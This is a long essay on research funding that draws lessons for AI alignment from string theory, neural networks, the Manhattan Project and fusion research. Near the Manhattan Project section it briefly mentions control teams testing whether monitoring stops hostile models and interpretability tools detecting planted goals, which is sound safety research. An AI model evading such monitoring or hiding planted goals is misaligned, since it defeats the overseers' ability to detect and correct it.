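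The counts don't explain why so few people working on other approaches were hired. Prestige may have kept them out, or departments may have had good scientific objections, as 4gravitons thinks they sometimes did. Later hiring is more informative. When string hiring fell, the jobs went mainly to people working on cosmology or on models closer to experiment. Woit (2012) complained in *Latest from the Rumor Mill* that departments still hired only in fashionable areas. Outsiders moved into biomedical subfields after eminent scientists died, but the decline in string hiring did not create a similar opening for other theories of quantum gravity, so a funder who wants alternatives has to pay for them directly.

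String theory has less support among physicists at large than its critics' complaints might suggest. In the *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025), conducted at a conference, 21% of respondents chose it as the best candidate for a theory of quantum gravity, and 51% had no opinion or chose "other". *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,675 responses to an open online questionnaire. String theory received 18.9%, and the other approaches listed received a combined 23.1%. Neither survey used a random sample or measured the opinions of the specialists who decide who gets jobs. Wolchover's impression is that the typical theorist in a prestigious department still thinks string theory has a good chance of being at least partly right.

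### Confidence without experiments

The philosopher Richard Dawid argued in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) that physicists can have good reasons to trust a theory before they can test it. Oriti (2017), in *No alternative to proliferation*, sets out his three arguments:

- Physicists have looked hard for another theory that does the same job and have not found one.
- The theory unexpectedly explains something it was not designed to explain. In 1996, for example, Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used string theory to calculate the entropy of a type of black hole, and got the formula that Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking had found by other means.
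- Earlier theories in the same tradition that had these two advantages later passed experimental tests.

Dawid thinks the arguments are strongest together, and he does not claim that they prove the theory. The first argument depends on how hard people have looked for alternatives. Suppose there is a 50% chance that string theory has no workable rival and a 50% chance that it has several. If rivals exist, a large and varied search might have a 40% chance of missing them all, so finding nothing would raise the probability that there are none from 50% to 71%. If only a few people were looking, the chance of missing them all might be 90%, and finding nothing would raise the probability only to 53%. If Smolin is right that there were almost no jobs for physicists working on alternatives, the lack of a good alternative is weak evidence for string theory.

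Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, replies that alternatives exist, and that under suitable assumptions any theory has none. The track record in the third argument is also doubtful. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) points out that Einstein checked general relativity against Mercury's orbit while developing it. His success is therefore a poor precedent for trusting a theory that has gone decades without a test. According to *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023), Dawid argued in 2020 that the starting probabilities the first argument needs are plausible in "a successful research field". But part of the dispute is whether quantum gravity research has been successful.

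Recent work makes the claim about alternatives more precise. In August 2025 Cliff Cheung and three colleagues showed that string theory's formulas for how strings scatter follow from a few assumptions, mainly that collisions don't concentrate energy at ever smaller points. Woit called the argument "sophistry" because physicists already knew that strings behave this way. In January 2026 Henriette Elvang and two colleagues derived one of the formulas from assumptions about ordinary particle theories. Most experts found this more striking, but Elvang's group assumed more symmetry than the real world has, and their result covers only an approximation to the full formula.

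Other physicists question whether it makes sense to talk about objects scattering in flat space at such tiny distances, where space may fluctuate wildly. Cheung answers that anyone who rejects the conclusion can now say which assumption to drop. That is progress, but the conclusion still rests on a lack of alternatives under assumptions that may be wrong, as Rovelli described. Slashdot's *After Empty Promises, Will String Theory Find New Uses?* (2026) summarises an article in which Cheung and the other researchers all want more alternatives to string theory.

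### Why the results differed

The best explanation is that biologists had quick experiments that could decide between rival ideas. String theory's history supports this. Physicists first developed it around 1970 as a theory of hadrons, the family of particles that includes protons. They soon learned that hadrons consist of quarks, and dropped strings as the fundamental description of hadrons. When theorists applied the same mathematics to gravity, no experiment could rule the theory out. Horgan's *Why String Theory Is Still Not Even Wrong* quotes Woit as saying that he is vindicated by the Large Hadron Collider's failure to find extra dimensions or supersymmetry, a predicted set of partner particles. But the theory does not require either to appear at energies the collider can reach, so string theorists could keep working on it.

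Genes were probably an easier problem, and two cases are not enough to fully separate the effect of this from the effect of feedback, because being easy to test is a large part of being easy. But the problem did not look easy in 1940, when most experts thought genes were made of protein rather than DNA. Even an easy problem can stay unsolved if nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

Luck clearly mattered too. Weaver could not have known that the genetic code would be nearly the same in all living things, so that results from bacteria would apply to people. According to FreakTakes, many of the key experiments failed or barely worked in the first five years. Luck can explain why the answer came in 1953 and not in 1970, but it explains less well how biologists rejected one mistaken idea after another.

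Greater diversity is a more serious rival explanation, since molecular biologists had more methods and more patrons than string theorists. But nearly all of them believed genes were made of protein until experiments changed their minds. Diversity probably helped by supplying those experiments, as did Weaver's money by paying for instruments. A patron can therefore sometimes create feedback as well as benefit from it, although no patron could have bought string theorists an instrument that detects strings.

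### Which parts of alignment resemble each field

Interpretability researchers often compare their work to biology. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 Anthropic study of one of the company's own models, likens the tools it uses to microscopes. Interpretability researchers have one advantage over biologists, which is that they can copy a model exactly, change any part of it and see the effect within minutes.

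Fast experiments are not always decisive, however. Meselson and Stahl's experiment was decisive because the three accounts of DNA replication they were testing predicted different results. Interpretability researchers often have one account of a mechanism and evidence that fits it. They would learn more from experiments that two rival groups agreed on in advance.

Under an alignment version of the phage treaty, researchers would study the same few openly released models with many methods, without favouring any research agenda. But nobody knows whether mechanisms found in one model are shared across models as widely as the genetic code is across organisms, so some researchers should check whether the main findings hold in very different models.

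Theoretical work on idealised agents has more in common with string theory, because experiments can't reach its subject and mathematical elegance can take the place of evidence. The likeness is only partial, though. String theorists had half the new jobs in their field around 2000, while very few people work on alignment theory. Smolin's complaint that string theory crowded out other approaches is therefore no reason to cut alignment theory, and if anything it applies to the larger agendas. Since so few people have looked for alternatives, a theorist's claim that an approach has none is very weak evidence.

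Alignment theorists can also expect their theories to be tested, as string theorists may never be able to, because companies are trying to build the systems that alignment theories describe. That test could come too late to be useful, so funders could ask theorists to derive at least one prediction about existing models that conflicts with a rival theory, and pay an experimental group to check it.

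## The neglect and revival of neural networks

Physicists who work on alternatives to string theory don't yet know whether they are right. Researchers on artificial neural networks were once in a similar position, and they turned out to be right. Most AI researchers turned away from the approach around 1970 and again in the 1990s, but today's leading AI systems all use it. This history is the obvious argument for funding unfashionable alignment agendas, though it is a much better reason to fund them cheaply as long-term insurance than to expect quick results.

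### The perceptron and its critics

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort patterns from examples. It assigns each input a weight, adds up the weights of the active inputs, and fires if the total is above a threshold. When it gives a wrong answer, a training rule adjusts the weights. The perceptron's main rival was symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols.

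Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who favoured symbolic AI, set out to show what perceptrons could not do. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, they proved that machines with one layer of adjustable weights have severe limits. The simplest example is a machine with two inputs that should fire only when exactly one of them is active. Suppose it fires when the weights of its active inputs, w₁ and w₂, add up to more than a threshold θ. It must not fire when neither input is active, so θ cannot be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ are each greater than θ. Their sum is therefore greater than θ, and the machine wrongly fires when both inputs are active.

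A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects that at least one input is active, another detects that both are, and the output fires when the first unit is active and the second is not. Researchers already knew this in the 1960s but had no good way to train several layers. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension [to several layers] is sterile", not a proof that ruled out such a training method.

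Many people nevertheless took the book as proof that the approach was hopeless. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, interviewed many of those involved and found that the field was already in crisis when the book appeared. Bernard Widrow's group had moved to signal processing for antennas and telephones. A team at the research institute SRI had turned to robotics after its money ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt, who died in 1971, carried on but could not get the money for a large machine. Marvin Denicoff, who managed grants at Rosenblatt's main funder, the US Office of Naval Research, said Rosenblatt had been unable to get it since well before the book appeared.

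Olazaran thinks symbolic AI won because it had stronger backing, including from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and because digital computers were improving fast. In a journal article on the same history, he argues that the "official" story, in which neural networks had to be abandoned, was a product of symbolic AI's success. His interviews support the claim that funding mattered. But he starts from a theory on which technical superiority never explains who wins a scientific dispute, so his study is a poor test of whether critics of neural networks had good technical reasons. They had at least one, since nobody could train the machines that Rosenblatt's supporters said would work.

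### Two revivals and another decline

Olazaran names 12 people who worked on neural networks in Europe, the United States and Japan in the 1970s, and says the list is incomplete. Most of them presented their work as neuroscience or psychology. Some began to meet regularly after a 1979 conference in California, and in 1986 a California group published two influential volumes. The volumes included back-propagation, a method that works backwards from an error to calculate how each weight in each layer contributed to it. Between 1986 and 1988 the field grew from about 200 researchers to 1,200. A study for ARPA, by then called DARPA, led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years, but the agency approved $33 million over 28 months.

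Neural networks then fell out of favor again. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, Hinton explains that in the 1990s other methods worked better on the modest amounts of data available. The BBC's *Vector Institute is just the latest in Canada's AI expansion* quotes him as saying that the approach he believed in "was regarded as silly".

In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) agreed to fund a programme on neural networks led by Hinton, at about $10 million over ten years. Its early members included Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). From 2005 the programme also ran a week-long summer school, which began with 28 participants.

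In 2012 Hinton and two students entered AlexNet, a neural network trained on 1.2 million labelled images, in a contest to label photographs. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a few years the largest technology companies had switched to neural networks.

### From the story to a funding policy

As advice to funders, the story becomes an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

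1. Experts dismissed neural networks.
2. A small group kept the approach alive at low cost.
3. The approach later won.
4. Funders should therefore keep other dismissed approaches alive.

Experts dismissed neural networks, and they were mostly right about the near term. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a large machine "would have been pointless" with the technology of the time. Hinton accepts that rival methods were getting better results in the 1990s. But the experts were wrong to infer from poor results on small computers that the approach would never work. If this case is typical, expert doubts are a better guide to what a research agenda will achieve in three years than in thirty.

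The revival cost more than CIFAR's $10 million, which paid mainly for bringing people together. Universities and other funders, including Canada's science research council, paid for much of the work. Canada's innovation ministry, ISED (2017), warns in an evaluation of CIFAR that this joint funding makes it difficult to attribute results to the institute. The field's researchers had survived the 1970s by finding jobs in neighbouring disciplines, not because any funder set out to preserve the field.

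Neural networks did succeed, but AlexNet had many layers and a training method that Rosenblatt lacked. Someone who had kept building larger versions of his original machine would still have failed.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires that the support made a difference and that dismissed approaches succeed often enough to justify supporting those that fail.

### The hardware lottery

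The main rival explanation for the revival of neural networks is that computers became fast enough and data became plentiful. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Training one is mostly multiplying big tables of numbers, but ordinary processors of the time handled instructions one after another and spent much of their time waiting for data from memory. Hooker points out that researchers had invented versions of back-propagation by 1963 and 1976, long before it became famous. Engineers built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but without a consumer market these were too expensive to keep improving. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy* similarly argues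 that neural networks could not have worked 20 years sooner because they would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon.

The solution was the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip designed to draw images for video games. GPUs do many simple calculations at once, and in the 2000s researchers began to train neural networks on them. Hooker notes that in 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and that a year later another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

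DARPA's experience fits this explanation. Its funding in the late 1980s was more than three times what CIFAR later spent, but it did not prevent the decline of the 1990s. A forecast that Olazaran quotes also fits. In 1987 the neural network researcher Terrence Sejnowski noted that the cost of computing was falling about tenfold every five years, and estimated that it would take about 25 more years before $3 million bought as much processing power as the brain has. AlexNet appeared 25 years later, although it needed far less processing power than that.

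If the Canadian programme had never existed, someone else would probably have produced a similar result soon. Hooker cites a deep network for classifying images that Dan Cireşan and colleagues trained on GPUs in 2011 in Switzerland, outside the programme. But Cireşan's colleagues had also kept working on neural networks when the field was unpopular, and faster chips would not have helped if everyone had abandoned it. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers develop algorithms for new hardware before it is widely available, which is the strongest case for what CIFAR did. Its programme kept a group of skilled people ready, which may have brought the revival forward by a few years.

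Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks, a current alternative to standard neural networks designed to cope better with rotated objects, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for standard networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the concern that chips optimised for Transformers could similarly hold back models that generate text by a different method, diffusion. Specialised hardware may therefore be one reason attention in computer science has narrowed. An alignment agenda that depends on an unusual kind of model could look unpromising for the same reason, so a funder should check whether a poor result came from the idea or from the tools used to test it.

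### Outsiders who stayed wrong

People tell the story of neural networks because the outsiders won. Rosenblatt, one of those outsiders, also worked on an idea that failed. In the 1960s he tested whether rats could acquire memories from other rats, when several laboratories were injecting extracts from the brains of trained animals into untrained ones. Nobody could reproduce the effect reliably, and the field died out. The Office of Naval Research supported an unconventional scientist but picked the wrong one of his ideas. According to Olazaran, it kept funding Rosenblatt's research on memory while it declined to fund his larger perceptrons.

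Other dismissed programmes have produced little despite decades of work. Physicists rejected cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can occur in a tabletop device at room temperature, soon after two chemists announced it in 1989. Small groups have pursued it ever since, and in 2019 a team funded by Google reported that several years of experiments had found no evidence for it. Researchers have looked for telepathy in university laboratories since the 1930s without finding an effect that sceptics can reproduce.

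Grant managers see many more of these cases than historians do. Denicoff told Olazaran that he had often heard people say they would have succeeded with "one more year" or "just one more million dollars". His theory was that a new field makes 80 or 90% of its progress within a few years. The theory was badly wrong about neural networks, but it could be right about most of the programmes he saw.

One famous success is compatible with a success rate of 20%, 1% or much less. To estimate the rate, historians would need a list of approaches that experts had dismissed, selected without regard to what happened later. Rejected grant applications from a single year might provide one. If the true rate is p, a 95% margin of error of m requires roughly 3.84p(1 − p)/m² cases. For a true rate of 5%, that is about 200 cases for a margin of three percentage points and about 460 for a margin of two. The applications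 would also have to be more than 40 years old, or the count would miss successes as slow as that of neural networks.

A funder who wants to copy CIFAR has to pay for a whole portfolio, because nobody could have known in 2004 which programme would become famous. The cost therefore includes CIFAR's other programmes. ISED counted 14 of them in 2017, and the ministry had given the institute $119 million since 1987. These programmes were not failures, and experts had not necessarily dismissed them, so they cannot be used to work out the missing success rate.

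### Insurance that pays out late

AlexNet came 43 years after Minsky and Papert's book and 26 years after the revival of 1986. It came only eight years after the Canadian programme started, but that programme began just as researchers were starting to use GPUs. A funder who had made the same grant in 1974 would have waited 38 years for AlexNet.

A rough calculation shows how much a deadline matters. Suppose keeping a dismissed agenda alive for ten years costs $10 million, and 5% of such agendas eventually succeed. Each success then costs $200 million on average, which is very cheap for something as important as modern AI. If only one success in ten arrives before the deadline, each timely success costs $2 billion, about twice what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026. That might still be worth paying to prevent a catastrophe, but the same money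 could go to agendas that are closer to working. These rates are invented, though the simple timing model gives similarly low odds of success within three years when the typical wait is decades.

A neglected alignment agenda could have a much shorter wait than neural networks did, depending on what it lacks. If it lacks an idea or a proof, AI models can now speed up the search. If researchers need more capable models to test their method on, AI companies are already building them, but those models may arrive only shortly before AI becomes dangerous. Sejnowski could forecast roughly when neural networks would have enough computing power. Funders can ask the people behind a doubted agenda for a similar forecast, and give priority to those who expect to have what they need in time.

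### The size of a small programme

The Canadian programme is a rough guide to how little it takes to keep an approach alive. About 15 people attended the meeting at which its founders asked for money, and the grant averaged $1 million a year. CIFAR's core budget was later about $21 million a year (Government of Canada, 2022). CIFAR's researchers stay at their own universities, and its programmes typically meet two or three times a year. Each programme runs for at least five years under the current rules, and outside experts review it before any renewal. The neural network programme, now called *Learning in Machines & Brains*, was first renewed in 2008, four years before AlexNet.

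A million dollars a year was enough because the members already had salaries, students and laboratories. Agent foundations has only a handful of staff and much less of this support. Paying 15 researchers $200,000 each would cost $3 million a year in salaries alone. It would be cheaper to find mathematicians and computer scientists who already have university posts, pay for part of their time and for regular meetings, and train a few students each year. The agenda would then have people who could expand it quickly if a result or a new tool made it look promising.

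## Wartime weapons programmes

The Canadian programme that sustained neural network research cost about $1 million a year and had no deadline. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, had a deadline and almost unlimited money. It is the most famous mission programme, a programme that funds research to reach a stated practical goal, often by a stated date. People who want a government to solve alignment quickly often ask for another Manhattan Project.

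The Manhattan Project had a narrow goal, but its leaders paid for several ways of reaching it at once, and they needed more than one of them. It is still often seen as one big bet. Chessen and Martell (2025), for example, call it "narrowly focused" and prefer Apollo as the model for a national AI programme.

### Several routes to one bomb

A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes enormous factories. Plutonium, discovered in 1941, is made from ordinary uranium in a reactor, and chemists can then extract it much more easily.

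*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) describes how the Manhattan Project's leaders decided which methods of separating uranium to pursue. Scientists had identified seven by 1941. In May 1942 the chemist James Conant, one of the project's overseers, wrote that five methods looked equally promising, but that some could deliver six months or a year later than others. Dropping some of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". General Leslie Groves, who took charge that September, thought that if one method was good and another was promising, the project should build both, because time mattered more than money. Nelson later used the project as an example in his theory of parallel development.

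Uranium and plutonium were good materials to pursue together because they were difficult for different reasons. Physicists understood uranium-235 fairly well but could hardly separate it, whereas plutonium was easier to separate but almost unknown. A setback with one was therefore little reason to expect a setback with the other.

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, gives the cost of each part.

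| Part of the project | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion plant (uranium) | 26% |
| Electromagnetic plant (uranium) | 24% |
| Thermal diffusion plant (uranium) | 1% |
| Hanford reactors and chemical plants (plutonium) | 20% |
| Los Alamos laboratory (bomb design) | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Everything else, including aircraft and overheads | 21% |

The Manhattan Project had cost $1.83 billion by August 1945, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. At its peak in June 1944, it employed about 125,000 people. The first bomb came six and a half years after the discovery of fission, but the government spent over 99% of the money in the last three years.

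### The failure of the plutonium gun

The simplest bomb design was a gun that fired one piece of fissile material into another to start an explosive chain reaction. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, put most of the laboratory's effort into a plutonium gun, because a design that worked for plutonium would need only small changes for uranium. As a backup, a small group studied implosion, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides. An even smaller group worked on a fusion bomb that nobody expected to finish during the war.

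In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, made by a different process. In a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of plutonium into another, the chain reaction would start before the pieces met, and the bomb would fizzle. By July further measurements had confirmed that the plutonium gun would not work. The uranium plants were also far behind schedule. As Lenfle points out, the project had no workable design for a plutonium bomb and lacked the uranium for the gun design.

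Oppenheimer was able to reorganise the laboratory around implosion in two weeks because the backup group had already produced important findings, although some scientists still doubted that implosion was possible. He kept enough people and equipment in place to restart the gun work within a month if the measurements turned out to be wrong. The laboratory settled the implosion design around the end of February 1945 and tested it on 16 July. The United States dropped a bomb of this type on Nagasaki on 9 August.

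Implosion, the backup, cost little compared with the plutonium production it protected. All of Los Alamos cost 4% of the Manhattan Project's total, and implosion was a minor part of the laboratory's work until July 1944. Plutonium production at Hanford cost 20%, and the plutonium would have been useless without implosion. Alignment funders could afford many backups if each cost as little relative to the work it protected.

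The uranium gun still worked, so the project did not depend on implosion alone. The United States used the gun design on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. But the plants were making only enough uranium for about one such bomb every two months, and in July 1944 nobody could be sure of getting even that.

The uranium route was also in trouble. The project had rejected thermal diffusion because it could not enrich uranium enough for a bomb. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using it only as a first step, to feed the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build the plant, and by spring 1945 the project had decided to run all three processes in series. Lenfle thinks this very probably saved the uranium route, and criticizes earlier theorists for treating parallel projects as competing options from which a manager eventually picks one.

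The processes were easy to combine because they all produced enriched uranium, though at different levels of enrichment. Some alignment methods can also be combined, since a developer can train a model with one and monitor it with another. As with repeated safety tests, the second method adds little if it misses the same faults as the first.

Even this project's engineers gave up on a good method, the centrifuge, which small teams got working after the war with fairly minor changes. Centrifuges turned out to be about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. According to Ord, the engineers had committed too early to one basic design and kept adjusting its details.

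### Authority, money and a known goal

The Manhattan Project combined concentrated authority with diverse methods, so it doesn't clearly support either concentrating or spreading effort. Lenfle considers powerful central management essential because someone had to compare the methods, combine them and move people between them. Sixteen independent institutes could have explored as many designs, but nobody could have moved most of their staff to implosion in two weeks. The project is therefore a reason to fund a large alignment organisation only if its leaders back several agendas and are willing to abandon their favourite.

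Experienced project managers react with distaste to the real story of the Manhattan Project, according to a paper co-written by Lenfle and quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020). The paper adds that the first ballistic missile project also combined trial and error with parallel trials.

The money mattered mainly because it bought factories. About two thirds went on construction and only 8% on scientific work. Ord distinguishes progress that depends on insight from progress that a government can buy with money and ordinary labour, and points out that no country could have found many more elite scientists during the war. Alignment has no obvious equivalent of a uranium plant, except perhaps computing power. Multiplying the budget by twenty would therefore probably speed up alignment research much less than it sped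 up the bomb, unless AI systems can supply the insight.

The project's biggest advantage was that physicists already had good reason to think a bomb was possible. They knew by 1939 that a splitting uranium atom releases energy and enough neutrons to split others. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

They were much less sure how big the job was. In October 1942 Groves asked scientists how accurately they could estimate the material needed for a bomb, and they said to within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer told to expect between ten and a thousand guests. British scientists had estimated in 1941 that a plant to make uranium bombs would cost $20 million, and the American plants cost more than 40 times that.

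But experiments kept reducing this uncertainty. R&D Today, reviewing a 2019 article by Lenfle and Thomas Gillier, describes theory and testing as so closely linked that it is nearly impossible to say which came first. A measurement revealed the failure of the plutonium gun more than a year before anyone needed the bomb.

### Programmes that came too late or did not matter

One successful programme cannot show how often such programmes succeed, but Ord notes that all five major powers in the war tried to develop an atomic bomb, which makes the history a rough natural experiment.

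| Country | Commitment during the war | A major obstacle | First bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Minor from 1939, major from 1942 | Ignored a key British report for months | 1945 |
| Soviet Union | Low priority from 1941, about 20 scientists in 1943 | Assumed a reactor layout that could not work with natural uranium | 1949 |
| Britain | Moderate from 1940, then joined the American effort | Lacked the industrial capacity | 1952 |
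| Germany | Moderate from 1939, downgraded in 1942 | Wrongly ruled out graphite for reactors | None |
| Japan | Moderate from 1941, about 100 researchers | Short of uranium | None |

One of the five programmes finished before the war ended, or one of four if the American and British efforts count as a single programme. This shows that knowing a goal is possible and wanting it badly are not enough to reach it. The figure is not a success rate for crash programmes, because only the United States ran one.

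The German physicists were not far behind at first. In April 1942 they achieved a net gain of neutrons in an experimental reactor, three months before the Americans. But they had measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it would not work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons. They relied instead on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. British scientists made the same mistake, but the Americans corrected them. Germany had also driven out many of its best physicists.

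Germany's V-2 rocket programme failed in a different way, because the rocket worked but didn't prevent defeat. Germany began firing it at cities in September 1944 and lost the war eight months later. Ord says Germany spent more on the V-2 than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. An alignment programme could similarly produce a method that works on the problem it was given but makes no difference, because companies don't adopt it or the danger comes from somewhere else.

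Even the American success depends on what counts as the deadline. In the comments on *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, one reader calls the project a failure because the war in Europe ended before the bomb was ready. Another replies that the real aim was to get a bomb before an enemy did. By that definition the project succeeded, but the rival the Americans feared most had downgraded its own programme in 1942. The Manhattan Project is therefore good evidence that a crash programme can work fast, but much weaker evidence that one can win a close race.

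### Proposals for a crash programme on AI safety

*Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment* proposes an institute with hundreds to thousands of researchers and as much computing power as the leading companies have. The institute would also hire people away from risky AI development. Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) suggests a "San Francisco Project" to solve the technical problem before companies build AI as capable as people.

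The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) sets out the most detailed plan. The US government would make the leading AI companies share their plans in confidence and work together on safety. The companies would train the riskiest models only in government data centres cut off from the internet. Outside scientists would get access to large models, and the government would fund a great deal of interpretability research. The government would also train models more powerful than companies could profitably build, to discover their dangers years early.

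These proposals share a name with a very different one. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* calls such labels "lossy abstractions". Here the label obscures the most important difference, which is that the commission's programme would build the hazard that the other proposals aim to protect against.

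The main objection to a crash programme on safety is that researchers have no agreed design to build. *Manhattan project for aligned AI* imagines a programme with dozens of top scientists and tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, and concludes that it would not succeed under 2022 conditions, because too few scientists agreed on what the problem was and nobody had a roadmap that a large team could follow. The post recommends first doing research to narrow down the roadmap. Alignment researchers have learned a lot since then, but if Christiano is right that no single current approach has better than even odds, they still have nothing like the gun-type uranium bomb, which the Americans trusted enough to use without a full test.

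Secrecy is another problem. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. A few colleagues checked the calculation and correctly found that it could not, but because of wartime secrecy no outsider reviewed their work. In 1954 Los Alamos scientists wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing to a hydrogen bomb, and the bomb they tested exploded with three times the predicted force. Ord thinks the wartime project should have had a separate team repeat the safety calculation and another argue against going ahead. An alignment project could do both in secret, but it would have fewer critics to choose from.

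The two kinds of project also have different reasons to keep secrets. The physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish his results on graphite, which probably helped keep Germany dependent on heavy water. But if an alignment team learns that a rival's safety method doesn't work, it should want the rival to know. Secrecy still makes sense for details that would help someone build more dangerous AI, although it may not last. Soviet spies obtained detailed plans of the implosion bomb, and Ord estimates that even with Los Alamos-level security, key AI ideas would reach rivals within about two months to two years. He concludes that developers can't put off safety research until they are about to build the most powerful systems.

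Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found disagreement about secrecy. Most of the works concern treaties, deterrence and regulation, so they offer little direct advice on dividing a research budget. Hatz argues that comparisons can be useful even when the two fields differ, because a difference can explain why a policy would fail. The lack of an agreed design is one such difference. She also repeats a warning from two of the reviewed authors against reasoning from a single case.

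The third objection is that a crash programme would start or intensify a race. The physicist Max Tegmark called the commission's plan a "suicide race" (*Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, 2024). The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was among those who opposed such a push (Semafor, *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence*, 2025). Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions behind racing also make it dangerous. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, its rivals have reason to go to war to prevent that, and the racing countries are more likely to lose control of what they build. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

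This objection is decisive against a crash programme to build superintelligence first, but it applies only partly to a crash programme on safety. Rivals have little reason to speed up if an institute studies existing models and publishes its safety methods, but they would have more reason to if a government trained the world's most powerful models, whatever the government's purpose. The Foundation for American Innovation accepts that its plan might produce a superintelligence by accident, but would rather take that risk in a controlled setting.

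People can also go on fearing a rival after it has stopped being a threat. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project to build the bomb before Germany did, yet the United States did surprisingly little spying to find out how far the German programme had got. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail. Ord still thinks racing was reasonable given what people knew at the time.

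### What the project suggests about short deadlines

The Manhattan Project is a strong argument for pursuing several approaches at once when time is short, funding cheap backups for the most promising one, and giving someone the authority to reassign people quickly. Lenfle thinks that with more time its managers would probably have done more basic research first, and that the bomb would then have taken years longer.

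This advice depends on at least some of the known routes being able to reach the goal in time. Suppose a programme has four routes, each with an independent 40% chance of working if the goal is reachable. If researchers are 95% sure that it is, running all four routes instead of one raises the chance of success from 38% to 83%. If they are only 30% sure, it raises the chance from 12% to 26%. The three extra routes cost the same in both cases, but in the second they add only about a third as much to the chance of success.

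Researchers also have to be able to tell when a route has failed. If Los Alamos had been unable to measure spontaneous fission, Oppenheimer would have had no reason to switch to implosion. Some alignment work already meets this condition. A control team can find out whether its monitoring stops a hostile team using today's models, and an interpretability team can find out whether its tools detect planted goals. A government could reasonably fund a crash programme on either. The harder task is getting a system far more capable than people to act as intended, and nobody has a measurement that would show researchers when to switch approaches.

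## Fusion energy and the War on Cancer

Later governments tried to follow the example of the Manhattan Project in peacetime. In January 1971 President Nixon called for "the same kind of concentrated effort that split the atom" to be turned on cancer. During the same decade the United States greatly increased its spending on fusion power, which officials hoped to demonstrate before 2000. Both efforts missed their target dates, partly for reasons that money could not fix, so alignment funders cannot count on avoiding similar delays by spending more.

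### Fusion forecasts and what happened

In a fusion reaction, light atomic nuclei join and release energy. The easiest fuel to use is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and it has to reach about 100 million degrees. Most researchers hold the hot gas, called a plasma, in place with magnets. They measure progress by the gain, Q, which is the fusion power produced divided by the power used to heat the plasma. Break-even is a Q of 1, and a power station would need a Q of more than 10.

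Rowberg's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (2000) reviews 42 years of congressional reports on the American fusion programme, which began in 1951. All but the last of these forecasts come from his history, and the last comes from a Department of Energy budget request.

| Year | Goal | Forecast date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Show that fusion is scientifically feasible | 1977–78 | Missed |
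| 1971 | The same, given adequate funding | 1980 | Missed |
| 1974 | Demonstration reactor | Late 1990s | Not built |
| 1980 | Demonstration reactor, as a target in law | 2000 | Not built |
| 1984 | Practical fusion power | 40 to 50 years away | Not yet due |
| 1995 | Demonstration reactor | About 2025 | Not built |

Some outsiders were more cautious. Congress's auditors at the GAO (1979) warned that nobody knew whether fusion would become commercially viable and that it would not solve the country's near- or mid-term energy problems.

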